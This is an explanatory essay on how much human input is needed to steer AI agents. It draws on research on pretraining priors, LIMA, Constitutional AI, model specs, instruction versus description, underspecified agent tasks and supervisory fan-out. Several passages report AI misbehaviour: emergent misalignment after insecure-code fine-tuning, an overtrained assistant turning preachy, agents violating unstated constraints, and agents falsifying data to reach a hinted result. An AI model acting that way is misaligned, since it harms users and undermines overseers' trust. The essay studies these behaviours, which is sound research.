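Another commenter offered evidence for the post. A language model trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice and praising Hitler, and researchers can often control this change through one or a few directions in the model's internal activity. This might suggest that the model represents goodness very simply. A third commenter replied that models probably have a direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain an elephant to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The number is meaningful to the model only because the model has already learned what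 an elephant is.

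## Why can a little human input steer a large pretrained model?

A person can get a story about an elephant from a language model with one short request, because she only has to supply what the model couldn't have predicted.

### The cost of an unlikely goal

Suppose an agent gives a goal $g$ the probability $p(g)$ before it hears from anyone. Each reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question doubles the probability of every goal that fits it, so a goal at 1 in 8 needs three answers. In general, the person has to supply

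$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p(g)} \text{ bits.}$$

A goal at 1 in $2^{40}$, or about one in a trillion, needs 40 bits.

A robot tidying a living room has to decide whether to keep or throw away each of 40 objects, so there are $2^{40}$ possible combinations. If it considers them all equally likely to be what its owner wants, she has to send 40 bits, one for each object. But if the robot runs on a model trained on a huge amount of human writing, in which people throw away crisp packets and keep their passports, it might give the right combination a probability of 1 in 8 as soon as she asks it to tidy up, and she then has to send only three more bits.

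A prior that favours common wishes makes the others cost more, as in the earlier example where an unusual owner needed 11 bits instead of 10. If people want $g$ with frequency $p(g)$ but the agent gives it probability $q(g)$, the average cost is

$$\sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{1}{q(g)} = H(G) + \sum_g p(g)\log_2\frac{p(g)}{q(g)}.$$

The last term is the penalty for a bad prior. It is zero if the prior matches what people want and positive otherwise. For example, if half of all owners want soap and half want spray, but the robot's prior gives soap a probability of 1,023/1,024, spray owners must supply 10 bits each. The average across all owners is then about 5 bits, compared with 1 bit if the robot had started at even odds.

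### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that large models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. The researchers started with a 65-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 of these from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 themselves.

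People compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. In 43% of cases, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the leading model. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation although none of its training examples contained one, and adding 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this.

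Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style to use with people. Style does seem to have been easier to teach than when to refuse. LIMA's training data included 13 examples of how to turn down a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. But it responded safely to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

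*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenged the claim about style. It compared a smaller model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of either maths problems or multi-step reasoning questions. The specialised models did far better on their own tasks, which is good evidence that more than a general chatbot style is involved. But they also had only 1,000 examples, so the result isn't evidence that people need to supply a lot of data.

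### Adding an ability or selecting one

Did the small datasets add abilities or only select ones the model already had? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure this. For a model $\theta$, they define the complexity of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ with the model's help:

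$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program's length doesn't include the model itself. If the model already has the ability, a short program can bring it out, and otherwise the program has to contain whatever is missing. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, and the lengths they report are upper limits on the minimum.

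One kind of program contains a compressed prompt with a few worked examples, and the model decompresses it. Text with probability $p$ under the model compresses to about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a prompt with high probability takes up very few bits.

A few hundred bytes can greatly improve a pretrained model's performance, but getting the best performance takes much more. Before any adaptation, three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Raising it to 78.4% took a program of 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as large. On a test of following instructions, the best scores took more than 10 million bits.

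The researchers also tried their methods on the same network with random parameters. It never scored above 1.1% on the maths problems, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. So the programs relied on what the model had learned in pretraining rather than teaching it maths from scratch.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' figure of 4,358 bits covers the finished program but not the example problems and trial runs that led to it. Someone who didn't already know which bits to send would have needed those too. School maths also has agreed answers, so the experiment shows how few bits can select an ability. Specifying what a person wants done with that ability may be harder.

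### Sixteen principles and 182,831 comparisons

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, did try to specify what people want in a few sentences. They worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. One of their principles asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The method has five steps:

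1. A model that RLHF has already made helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. The researchers pick a principle at random, and the model uses it to criticise its answer and write a better one. They repeat this several times.
3. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the improved answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and another model chooses between them using one of 16 principles.
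5. The researchers fit a reward model to these choices and train the assistant on it, as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the second assistant. The people who supplied its labels were asked only which answer was more harmless, which probably rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers who judged the final models were told to prefer answers that weren't evasive.

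Step 4 produced 182,831 comparisons, but no person made any of them. By the data processing inequality, they can't contain more information about people's wishes than the principles, prompts and models that produced them. The researchers supplied the word "polite", and the model had learned what it means from human writing. This may be why using more principles in step 2 didn't noticeably affect how harmless the revised answers were, though many of the principles were also quite similar to each other.

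The short list didn't replace all human input either. People had written 42,496 of the provoking prompts, and the researchers used 135,296 human comparisons to teach the assistant to be helpful.

Short principles have a big advantage over labels because people can read them. Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can understand the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. But if every comparison depends on the same few sentences, a flaw in the wording can affect all of them. When the researchers trained for too long, the assistant became preachy and told people who had asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The researchers recommend studying the principles carefully because they contain so few bits.

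### Why have the specifications grown?

In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, at over 35,000 tokens according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026). The earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, whereas this one explains the reasons behind its guidance, because Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons will generalise better to new situations. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including conversations, responses and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because Anthropic expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts.

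The table gives rough sizes for these inputs, assuming one bit per character for the principles, 3 bits per token (Ord's estimate for pretraining text) for the constitution and the LIMA examples, and a person who sends 10 bits per second.

| Input | Bits | Time to send | What supplied the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues' 16 principles for comparing answers | 2,300 | 4 minutes | Pretraining, and human feedback on helpfulness |
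| Vergara-Browne and colleagues' short maths program | 4,358 | 7 minutes | Pretraining, and a search through examples |
| Anthropic's 2026 constitution | 105,000 | 3 hours | Pretraining, and data that Claude generated |
| Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples | 2.3 million | 8 working days | Pretraining |

These times cover only sending the text, and deciding what to write takes far longer. At OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, the company's equivalent document. It was already 63 pages long in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*.

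These documents grew even as the models got better at guessing what people mean. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether an advanced model could work everything out from a short goal such as "be helpful and safe". OpenAI agrees that some rules become unnecessary. For example, it used to tell models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but they now learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

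But OpenAI argues that intelligence can't settle which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI's rules say the model should write it without insisting on discussing the ethics first. People have written many business plans and many criticisms of tobacco companies, so a model could plausibly respond either way. If OpenAI doesn't choose between these responses, the model's behavior will depend on accidents of its training.

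A longer document also lets employees and the public see what the company has chosen and argue about it. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. Because some of the text is there for human readers, the length of these documents doesn't measure how many bits a model needs.

### When a small signal selects the wrong thing

If a small signal can bring out good behaviour that a model has already learned, it can presumably bring out bad behaviour too. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling responses to general prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure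 code presented as educational.

The cost formula suggests an explanation. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in $2^{10}$ that it should play an assistant who is malicious about everything, and 1 in $2^{20}$ that it should play one who is malicious only when writing code. Both assistants would write the insecure code, so after training on the examples, the generally malicious one is still about a thousand times as likely as the other. Picking out the narrow one would take another 10 bits, which the examples don't contain. When the code is meant to be educational, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples aren't evidence against the role the model already had.

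These probabilities are invented, and training a neural network doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Still, this account would explain why the effect depends on the purpose of the insecure code. It also suggests that a small signal tends to select the most likely behaviour that fits it, which may not be the behaviour the person wanted. OpenAI describes a similar problem in its training, where a model can give the right answers for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

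### Unusual people and new situations

An accurate prior can still serve some people badly. Suppose one owner in 1,000 keeps her best vase on the floor, the rest keep it on a shelf, and a robot's prior matches these rates. The robot confuses the words "floor" and "shelf" 1% of the time. If it hears "floor", the probability that the owner wants the vase on the floor rises from 0.1% to only 9%, because most of the times it hears "floor", the owner said "shelf". She has to say it twice to raise the probability to 91%, and three times to reach 99.9%. The robot is reasoning correctly, but the unusual owner has to repeat herself, while an owner who wants the shelf only has to say so once.

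Some people's wishes are common in life but rare in the text that models learn from. These people are at a disadvantage every time they ask a model for something, because it starts with a bad prior about what they want.

One remedy is to leave more of the decision to individual users. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, it removed most of the detailed rules about style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the company reasoned that the right style depends on a person's language, culture and preferences, and that their feedback and the context are the evidence for what they prefer. OpenAI lets a model adjust its tone in response to hints. But it wants the model to depart from an objective view only if the user or developer explicitly asks, because otherwise the model could end up telling people whatever they seem to want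 to hear.

New situations are difficult because models may have no relevant human writing to learn from. People have written a lot about how to supervise an employee, but much less about how to supervise an agent that can run a thousand copies of itself. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. In new situations, models that do this would rely even more on a prior that has had little chance to be tested.

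A model can make its guesses easier to correct by stating them. Infobae gives an example from the new Model Spec in which a user asks for help comparing job offers. The model may assume that she still wants predictable hours because she mentioned this before, but it should tell her about the assumption and let her change it. If she no longer cares about her hours, she can then say so in a few words. If the model didn't state the assumption, she would first have to notice that something was wrong with its ranking of the jobs.

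## When should a person give instructions, and when describe what matters?

The owner of the oak table could give her robot an instruction ("Use the wood soap on this table") or a description ("Wood needs wood soap"). In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found that the better choice depends on the horizon $H$, the number of decisions the agent will make based on one sentence.

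### When a description overtakes an instruction

The speaker can see the agent's present situation but doesn't know which ones it will meet later. If a sentence $u$ earns $U_{\text{now}}$ in the present situation and $U_{\text{later}}$ in an average later one, its value per decision is

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{later}}(u).$$

Suppose the instruction earns 2 points on the table and nothing on later furniture, where the robot goes back to guessing. The description earns only 1.5 points on the table, because the robot might not recognise varnished oak as wood, but it earns 1 point on each later piece.

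| Decisions per sentence ($H$) | Value of the instruction | Value of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.05 |

The description wins from $H = 2$. In general, it wins once

$$H > 1 + \frac{\text{points it loses now}}{\text{points it gains in each later situation}},$$

which is 1.5 here. If the robot were sure to misunderstand the description at first and earned nothing on the table, the two sentences would draw level at $H = 3$.

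### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers and colleagues built their model around a guide who advises a tourist on picking mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures. Green is worth 2 points and blue −2, spots are worth 1 and stripes −1, and red and solid are worth nothing. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch containing three different kinds.

An instruction names one kind of mushroom, and a tourist who takes it literally picks that kind wherever it grows and picks at random everywhere else. A description gives the value of one feature. The tourist discards every reward function that contradicts the description, averages over the rest, and usually picks the mushroom with the highest average reward.

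Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a striped blue one (−3). The model gives these values to three true or helpful things the guide could say:

| What the guide says | Points now | Points per later patch | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | $H = 1$ |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | $H$ is 2 to 4 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | $H$ is 5 or more |

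The instruction helps little in later patches because spotted red mushrooms grow in only a third of patches. The remark about green doesn't help in the first patch, where nothing is green, but it earns the most over five patches. In Sumers and colleagues' own example, the guide's best advice also changes, from the mushroom in view to a warning about blue and then to the value of green.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, had already run simulations in which the guide gave only descriptions once the horizon $H$ was greater than 2. That threshold depends on the patches being small. In a patch of three mushrooms, one feature often singles out the best. In larger patches it often doesn't, but the guide can always name the best mushroom in an instruction, and so has reason to keep giving instructions at longer horizons.

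### Reading between the lines

If a friend says she ate some of the cookies, most people conclude she didn't eat them all, because she would have said so if she had. Sumers and colleagues designed a "pragmatic" listener that applies this reasoning to advice. It assumes the guide chose her sentence by the noisy-choice formula used earlier for feedback, with sentences as the options. It then works out which values would make that sentence a good choice. "Take the spotted red one" suggests to this listener that spots are worth something, since the guide passed over the solid red mushroom.

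How far the listener should generalize this conclusion depends on the guide's horizon. Suppose a patch has only a striped red mushroom (−1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3), and the guide is thinking only about that patch. She says to take the striped red one because it is the least bad. A listener that believes she is also thinking about later patches may conclude that striped red mushrooms are good and keep picking them. In the earlier simulations, a listener that overestimated the guide's horizon did worse than one that took her words literally.

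A listener that underestimates the horizon misses useful information. Suppose the guide says "Green is worth 2" beside a patch with no green mushrooms. A listener that assumes $H = 1$ learns nothing about green, because it judges sentences only by how much they help in this patch, and this one would be equally unhelpful there whatever green was worth.

Milli and Dragan's advice, to assume that people aren't teaching unless there is good reason to think so, would favour the short horizon. Sumers and colleagues' alternative is to infer the horizon from the sentence. If $w$ stands for the values of the features and $s$ for the patch, the listener calculates

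$$P(w \mid u, s) \propto \sum_H P(u \mid w, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(w).$$

For example, suppose guides who have only the present patch in mind give instructions 80% of the time, and other guides do so 20% of the time. A listener that starts at even odds and hears an instruction will think there is an 80% chance that the guide has only this patch in mind, and will mostly confine what it learns to this patch. If it hears a description instead, it will put that chance at 20% and mostly apply what it learns to other patches too.

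### What 99 human guides said

To test whether people choose their words this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed both comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 sentences. Participants saw the tourist's first patch and knew whether he would visit zero, one or three more, which they couldn't see. They had learned what every feature was worth, and chose each sentence from nine instructions and 16 descriptions.

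People preferred instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when he had more. Almost everyone used both. The researchers then gave the sentences to several simulated listeners and measured how well each would do in an average patch, where picking at random earns 0 and perfect knowledge earns 1.75. In a second test, the listeners could also learn from their own picks. The last column shows their regret, the points they lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best available mushroom.

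| Listener | Points per patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | – | 12.14 |
| Takes the sentence literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes $H = 1$ | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes $H = 4$ | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers $H$ | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows the true $H$ | 0.93 | 9.42 |

One sentence of advice therefore cut regret by up to 22%. The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more per patch than the one that knew it, because people didn't always speak as the theory predicts for a given number of patches. Its regret was higher, though, and both differences are tiny. Assuming $H = 1$ hurt performance more than assuming $H = 4$, but about two-thirds of the tourists had more than one patch to visit. If most had only one, assuming $H = 4$ might have hurt more.

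Nearly all of the benefit came from instructions. Reading between the lines raised the value of instructions by 0.42 points per patch but lowered the value of descriptions by 0.07. The pragmatic listener assumes the guide will say whatever earns the most points, true or false. For example, in the patch with the spotted red mushroom, a claim that spots are worth 2 would raise the tourist's expected score from 0.77 to 0.99, because he would pick the mushroom more reliably. Real participants almost always gave the true value, so this distrust was unnecessary. A listener that read between the lines of instructions but believed descriptions would have earned about 0.97 points.

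Taking instructions literally also limits an agent that can learn for itself. In 57% of their instructions, people named something other than the spotted green mushroom, the best of the nine kinds, often because the patch didn't have one. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms has to keep taking them even after it learns that spotted ones are better.

The experiment was much simpler than most conversations. The guide could say only one sentence, both sides knew what every word meant, and each pick was separate, so the tourist never had to plan. An owner in her kitchen could say both "Use the wood soap on this table" and "Wood needs wood soap" in a few seconds. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) deals with sentences that mix instruction and description. In its model, a speaker chooses her words partly to get the right action and partly to describe what she wants.

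### Instructions for a job with many steps

When a job takes planning, an instruction can name anything from a single movement to the whole job. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, trained simulated robots on 20 household tasks with instructions at several levels of detail. A program tracked the state of the room and gave the robot its next instruction. At the most detailed level, each step usually took one action, such as soaking the rag. At the least detailed level, the instruction might simply be to clean the shoes.

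Robots did best with the most detailed and the vaguest instructions, and worse in between. The researchers link the good results with vague instructions to robots that relied on what they saw and made little use of the words. In a room with dirty shoes and a rag, for example, a robot can do the right thing without understanding the request. Success with short goals in familiar rooms is therefore weak evidence that a robot would follow an unusual goal.

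Word count was a poor guide to how much an instruction left open, since the most detailed instructions averaged 41 words and the vaguest 33. The number of facts the robot had to track at once was a better measure. To clean two shoes, for example, the robot must hold the rag, keep it wet, remember that the first shoe is clean, and get to the second.

### What the speaker leaves out

Every request leaves some decisions to the agent, but the speaker may not be equally happy with every choice. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper about the limits of natural language as a replacement for programming languages, distinguish real indifference from several kinds of preference that a speaker leaves unstated. Suppose an owner says only "Clean the kitchen before my parents come":

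| What she didn't mention | Her preference | What would help the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Which sponge to use | None | Nothing, since any sponge will do |
| Keeping the child's drawing on the fridge | Clear, but too obvious to say | Knowing what families value |
| Where the spices go | She discovers it when she sees them moved | Showing her, and letting her change it |
| Which job to do first | She trusts the robot to choose well | Good judgement about cleaning |

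Wagner and colleagues call the freedom in the first row strong autonomy, because the speaker would accept any choice. In the last row the robot has only weak autonomy, because it may choose without asking but a bad choice would still be a failure. The words are the same in every row, so the robot needs other evidence to tell the cases apart. It may throw away the drawing if it always takes her silence for indifference, but if it never does, it will ask her about things she doesn't care about, such as sponges.

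When the guide says that green is worth 2, Sumers and colleagues' listener also infers that the features she didn't mention probably matter less. This makes sense if the guide can say only one thing and picks the most useful. But the owner left out the drawing because she thought its importance was obvious, and a robot that made the same inference would conclude that the drawing was unimportant.

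If she tries to leave nothing out, she soon needs too many words. Wagner and colleagues calculate that picking out one image from all possible colour images of 250 by 250 pixels takes 1.5 million bits, or at least 300,000 characters. That is as long as a novel, and the typist from earlier would need more than eight hours to type it. They argue that beyond some level of detail, making the thing directly takes less effort than describing it.

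Their formula for that level can't be quite right, because it adds the full effort of translating into everyday language even when the speaker would accept any result and so needn't say anything. The broader point still seems sound. Someone who wants one particular picture is better off drawing it, or editing the agent's attempt, than adding more adjectives.

### When agents don't know what is missing

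In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what language-model agents do when a request leaves out something that matters. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and wrote versions with the goal, context or constraints missing or ambiguous. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four sets of software for managing tools and context, in 20,160 runs.

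| What the request left out | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent without a goal usually gets stuck, so the user can tell that something is missing. An agent without the constraints finishes as often as one that has them, so the user gets no such warning. The agents also rarely asked about constraints. The researchers estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing.

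The researchers removed rules from the request, gave the agents tools that would break those rules, and then judged the agents by the missing rules, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that the agents were reckless. Some of the rules may have been impossible to guess. When the rules were ambiguous instead of missing, agents kept to them in 47% of runs, so even an unclear warning helped a lot. Huang, Li and colleagues recommend that users first state what the agent may do and which data it may use.

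Filling gaps in a request also seems to be a different skill from following complete instructions. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on complete requests but the lowest average success rates on the incomplete versions.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents on requests whose missing requirements they could discover by looking around. For instance, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should check for active projects and files without backups. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This result probably overstates how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. Newer models have also since overtaken the ones tested.

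*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined three research agents and warns that when a request leaves something out, they may answer a broader or different question from the one the user meant. They may do so with plenty of citations and usually no sign that anything was missing. For example, a patient who asks about a drug without mentioning her age might get a good answer for someone of a different age.

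### Things people would rather not say

A person may also leave something out because she doesn't want to be responsible for saying it. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, people delegated tasks to machines in situations where cheating paid. They asked for more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine what to do, for example by setting a general goal. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80% of people cheated when they set goals, and fewer did when they had to write rules. A person who sets a goal such as maximising profit can avoid mentioning the lie that a rule would have to spell out.

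Two problems complicate the case for descriptions on long tasks. An agent that is good at inferring unstated wishes will also be good at inferring dishonest ones, and an agent may break rules to reach a goal even if its user never wanted it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) separates these problems by presenting each of 40 scenarios in two versions. In one, the user demands a result, such as a statistically significant finding. In the other, she only mentions that a good result would be rewarded. If an agent falsifies data in the second version, it can't be because she ordered the result. If an agent can't tell what a user is hinting at, it could ask whether she wants the figures changed, and she would then have to say so or drop the idea.

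## How much human input does a more autonomous agent need?

The longer an agent works from one sentence, the more it helps if that sentence describes what matters. But most people also check on the agent, answer its questions and change their minds. How often they need to give this further input depends on how much the agent decides alone.

### From operator to observer

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. It focuses especially on supervisory control, where a person directs a partly autonomous machine from time to time instead of steering it continuously. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's scales of autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

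Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents by the role left to the user. Their example at every level is an agent asked to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user still sends |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on demand | The plan and every important decision |
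| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks | Edits to the plan and the work, and her own share of the tasks |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for her views | Preferences, comments and requests for changes |
| Approver | Decides nearly everything | Passwords, and a yes or no to important steps |
| Observer | Decides everything | Nothing, unless she presses the emergency off-switch |

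Input becomes rarer towards the bottom of the table, though not steadily. Feng and colleagues expect the most frequent and richest exchanges when the user is a collaborator, because an operator does much of the work herself and has less to discuss.

Individual signals don't always become more general as the agent becomes more autonomous, either. A consultant might describe what she wants from the report, while an approver only accepts or rejects the format the agent has picked, which conveys at most one bit. The approver can give more general signals before the agent starts, by telling it which kinds of action need her permission. A rule that covers anything involving a login screen, for example, applies even to websites neither of them has seen yet. An observer gives only her original request, so the agent has to rely on its prior for everything the request leaves open.

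Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. To measure how much help an agent needs, they suggest first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it misses a target success rate, a person approves or rejects its actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and so on until it reaches the target. The result is the least involvement that works. They report no results from this test, which would give only a level from one to five. To work out how many agents she can manage, a person also needs to know how many minutes of her time each will take.

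### One person, ten robots

Robotics researchers have measured this for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the idea that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. Its neglect time, $NT$, is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. If each round of attention takes a time $IT$, the robot needs a fraction $IT/(IT+NT)$ of the user's time. The number of robots she can run at once, called the fan-out, is one divided by that fraction:

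$$FO = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

A robot that can work unattended for nine minutes (its neglect time) after one minute of attention takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so one operator can run ten. Doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes would let the operator run 19, and so would halving the attention each robot needs to 30 seconds.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to need help, but also gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that accepts orders written in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. If the robot ran for 90 minutes on each order, but each order took 15 minutes to write, one person could run only seven robots.

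The "+1" counts the robot that the operator is attending to, which assumes that this robot keeps working during that time. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, point out that not all robots do. A car moves while its driver steers it but can hardly be neglected, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot does nothing during a day of setup and then runs for days or months.

### Why ten is too many

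The attention each robot needs depends on how many robots there are, although the formula makes it look fixed. Olsen and Goodrich divide this attention into four parts: choosing which robot to help, working out what has happened to it, deciding what it should do, and giving it the command. Giving the command is rarely the largest part. They think that regaining context probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. A faster way to give commands would therefore help with only a small part of the job.

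Suppose each round of attention takes one minute plus six seconds for every robot the owner has to keep track of. With a neglect time of nine minutes, the number of robots $N$ satisfies

$$N = 1 + \frac{540}{60 + 6N},$$

with times in seconds. This gives about 6.5 robots instead of ten. If the neglect time doubles, she can run ten instead of the 19 that the simple formula predicts. Doubling the robots' independence raises her capacity by only about half.

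Software can choose which robot a user attends to next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a system that always shows the user the robot making the least progress. If one robot has a broken wheel, the system will keep showing her that robot when she should abandon it. She may also need longer to understand a robot's situation if she doesn't know why the system picked it.

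Robots also have to wait for their owner. Suppose ten robots each need one minute of help after nine minutes of work on average, and both times vary at random (with exponential distributions). A standard queueing calculation gives about 7.5 robots working at any moment, 0.8 getting help, and 1.7 waiting. The owner is still idle 17% of the time, because the robots' requests are unevenly spaced. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) takes a queueing approach to a similar problem, where a few remote pilots share responsibility for a larger number of aircraft.

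*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) tested the effect of waiting in simulations of unmanned aircraft. Accounting for waiting cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation. In a highly automated system where operators only had to deal with exceptions, the reduction was still 36%. Applied to the ten robots above, these reductions would leave about three and six robots, respectively.

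People also misjudge how long a robot can manage alone. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and timing how long the robots made progress without a person. These measurements were consistently too high. Videotapes showed that real users redirected robots before they got stuck, and gave them short, easy goals because the users didn't trust them with longer ones.

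In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) separate how long a robot can work alone from how long its user thinks it can. They found that the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can run, both overestimate it, and that the true number falls further below the robot's potential as the gap between these two times grows. If a robot can work alone for nine minutes but its user trusts it for only four, she can run five robots. If she trusts it for 14 minutes, she can cycle through 15 robots, but each stands idle for five minutes in every 15, so only ten are working on average.

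Software agents cause similar problems. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 14 developers ran several AI coding sessions at once, and all of them said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took extra effort. One felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" and sometimes missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. Another found the long logs overwhelming and asked the agents for summaries. These are impressions, so they don't give a fan-out figure, but they fit the view that keeping up with agents is harder than giving them orders.

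### If errors double at every step

Fan-out accounts for minutes of attention but not for how much information a person must send in them. Control theory gives an exact answer for one kind of task, keeping an unstable machine under control over a limited channel.

Suppose an owner steers a heavy trolley by radio. The trolley can't sense its position, and any deviation from the planned line grows by a factor $\lambda$ at every step. If the controller knows the deviation to within a range of width $w$, one step later the range is $\lambda w$ wide. A signal of $B$ bits can divide it into $2^B$ equal parts and say which part is right, which leaves a range of width $\lambda w/2^B$. To stop the range from growing, the signal must satisfy

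$$B \ge \log_2 \lambda.$$

If the deviation doubles at each step, the minimum is one bit per step. Exactly one bit only keeps the range the same size, so she needs slightly more if bumps in the floor keep adding new errors. If she sends a signal every $k$ steps, the range grows by a factor of $\lambda^k$ between signals, and each signal needs at least $k \log_2 \lambda$ bits.

| What happens to a deviation at each step | Bits per step | Bits per signal, every 10 steps | Bits per signal, every 100 steps |
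|---|---|---|---|
| It shrinks by 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It grows by 1% | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| It grows by 10% | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 |
| It doubles | 1 | 10 | 100 |

This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. For a linear system with several unstable parts, the minimum data rate is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of their growth factors, so two deviations that each double every step need two bits per step. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version and Nair and Evans with a version for noisy systems.

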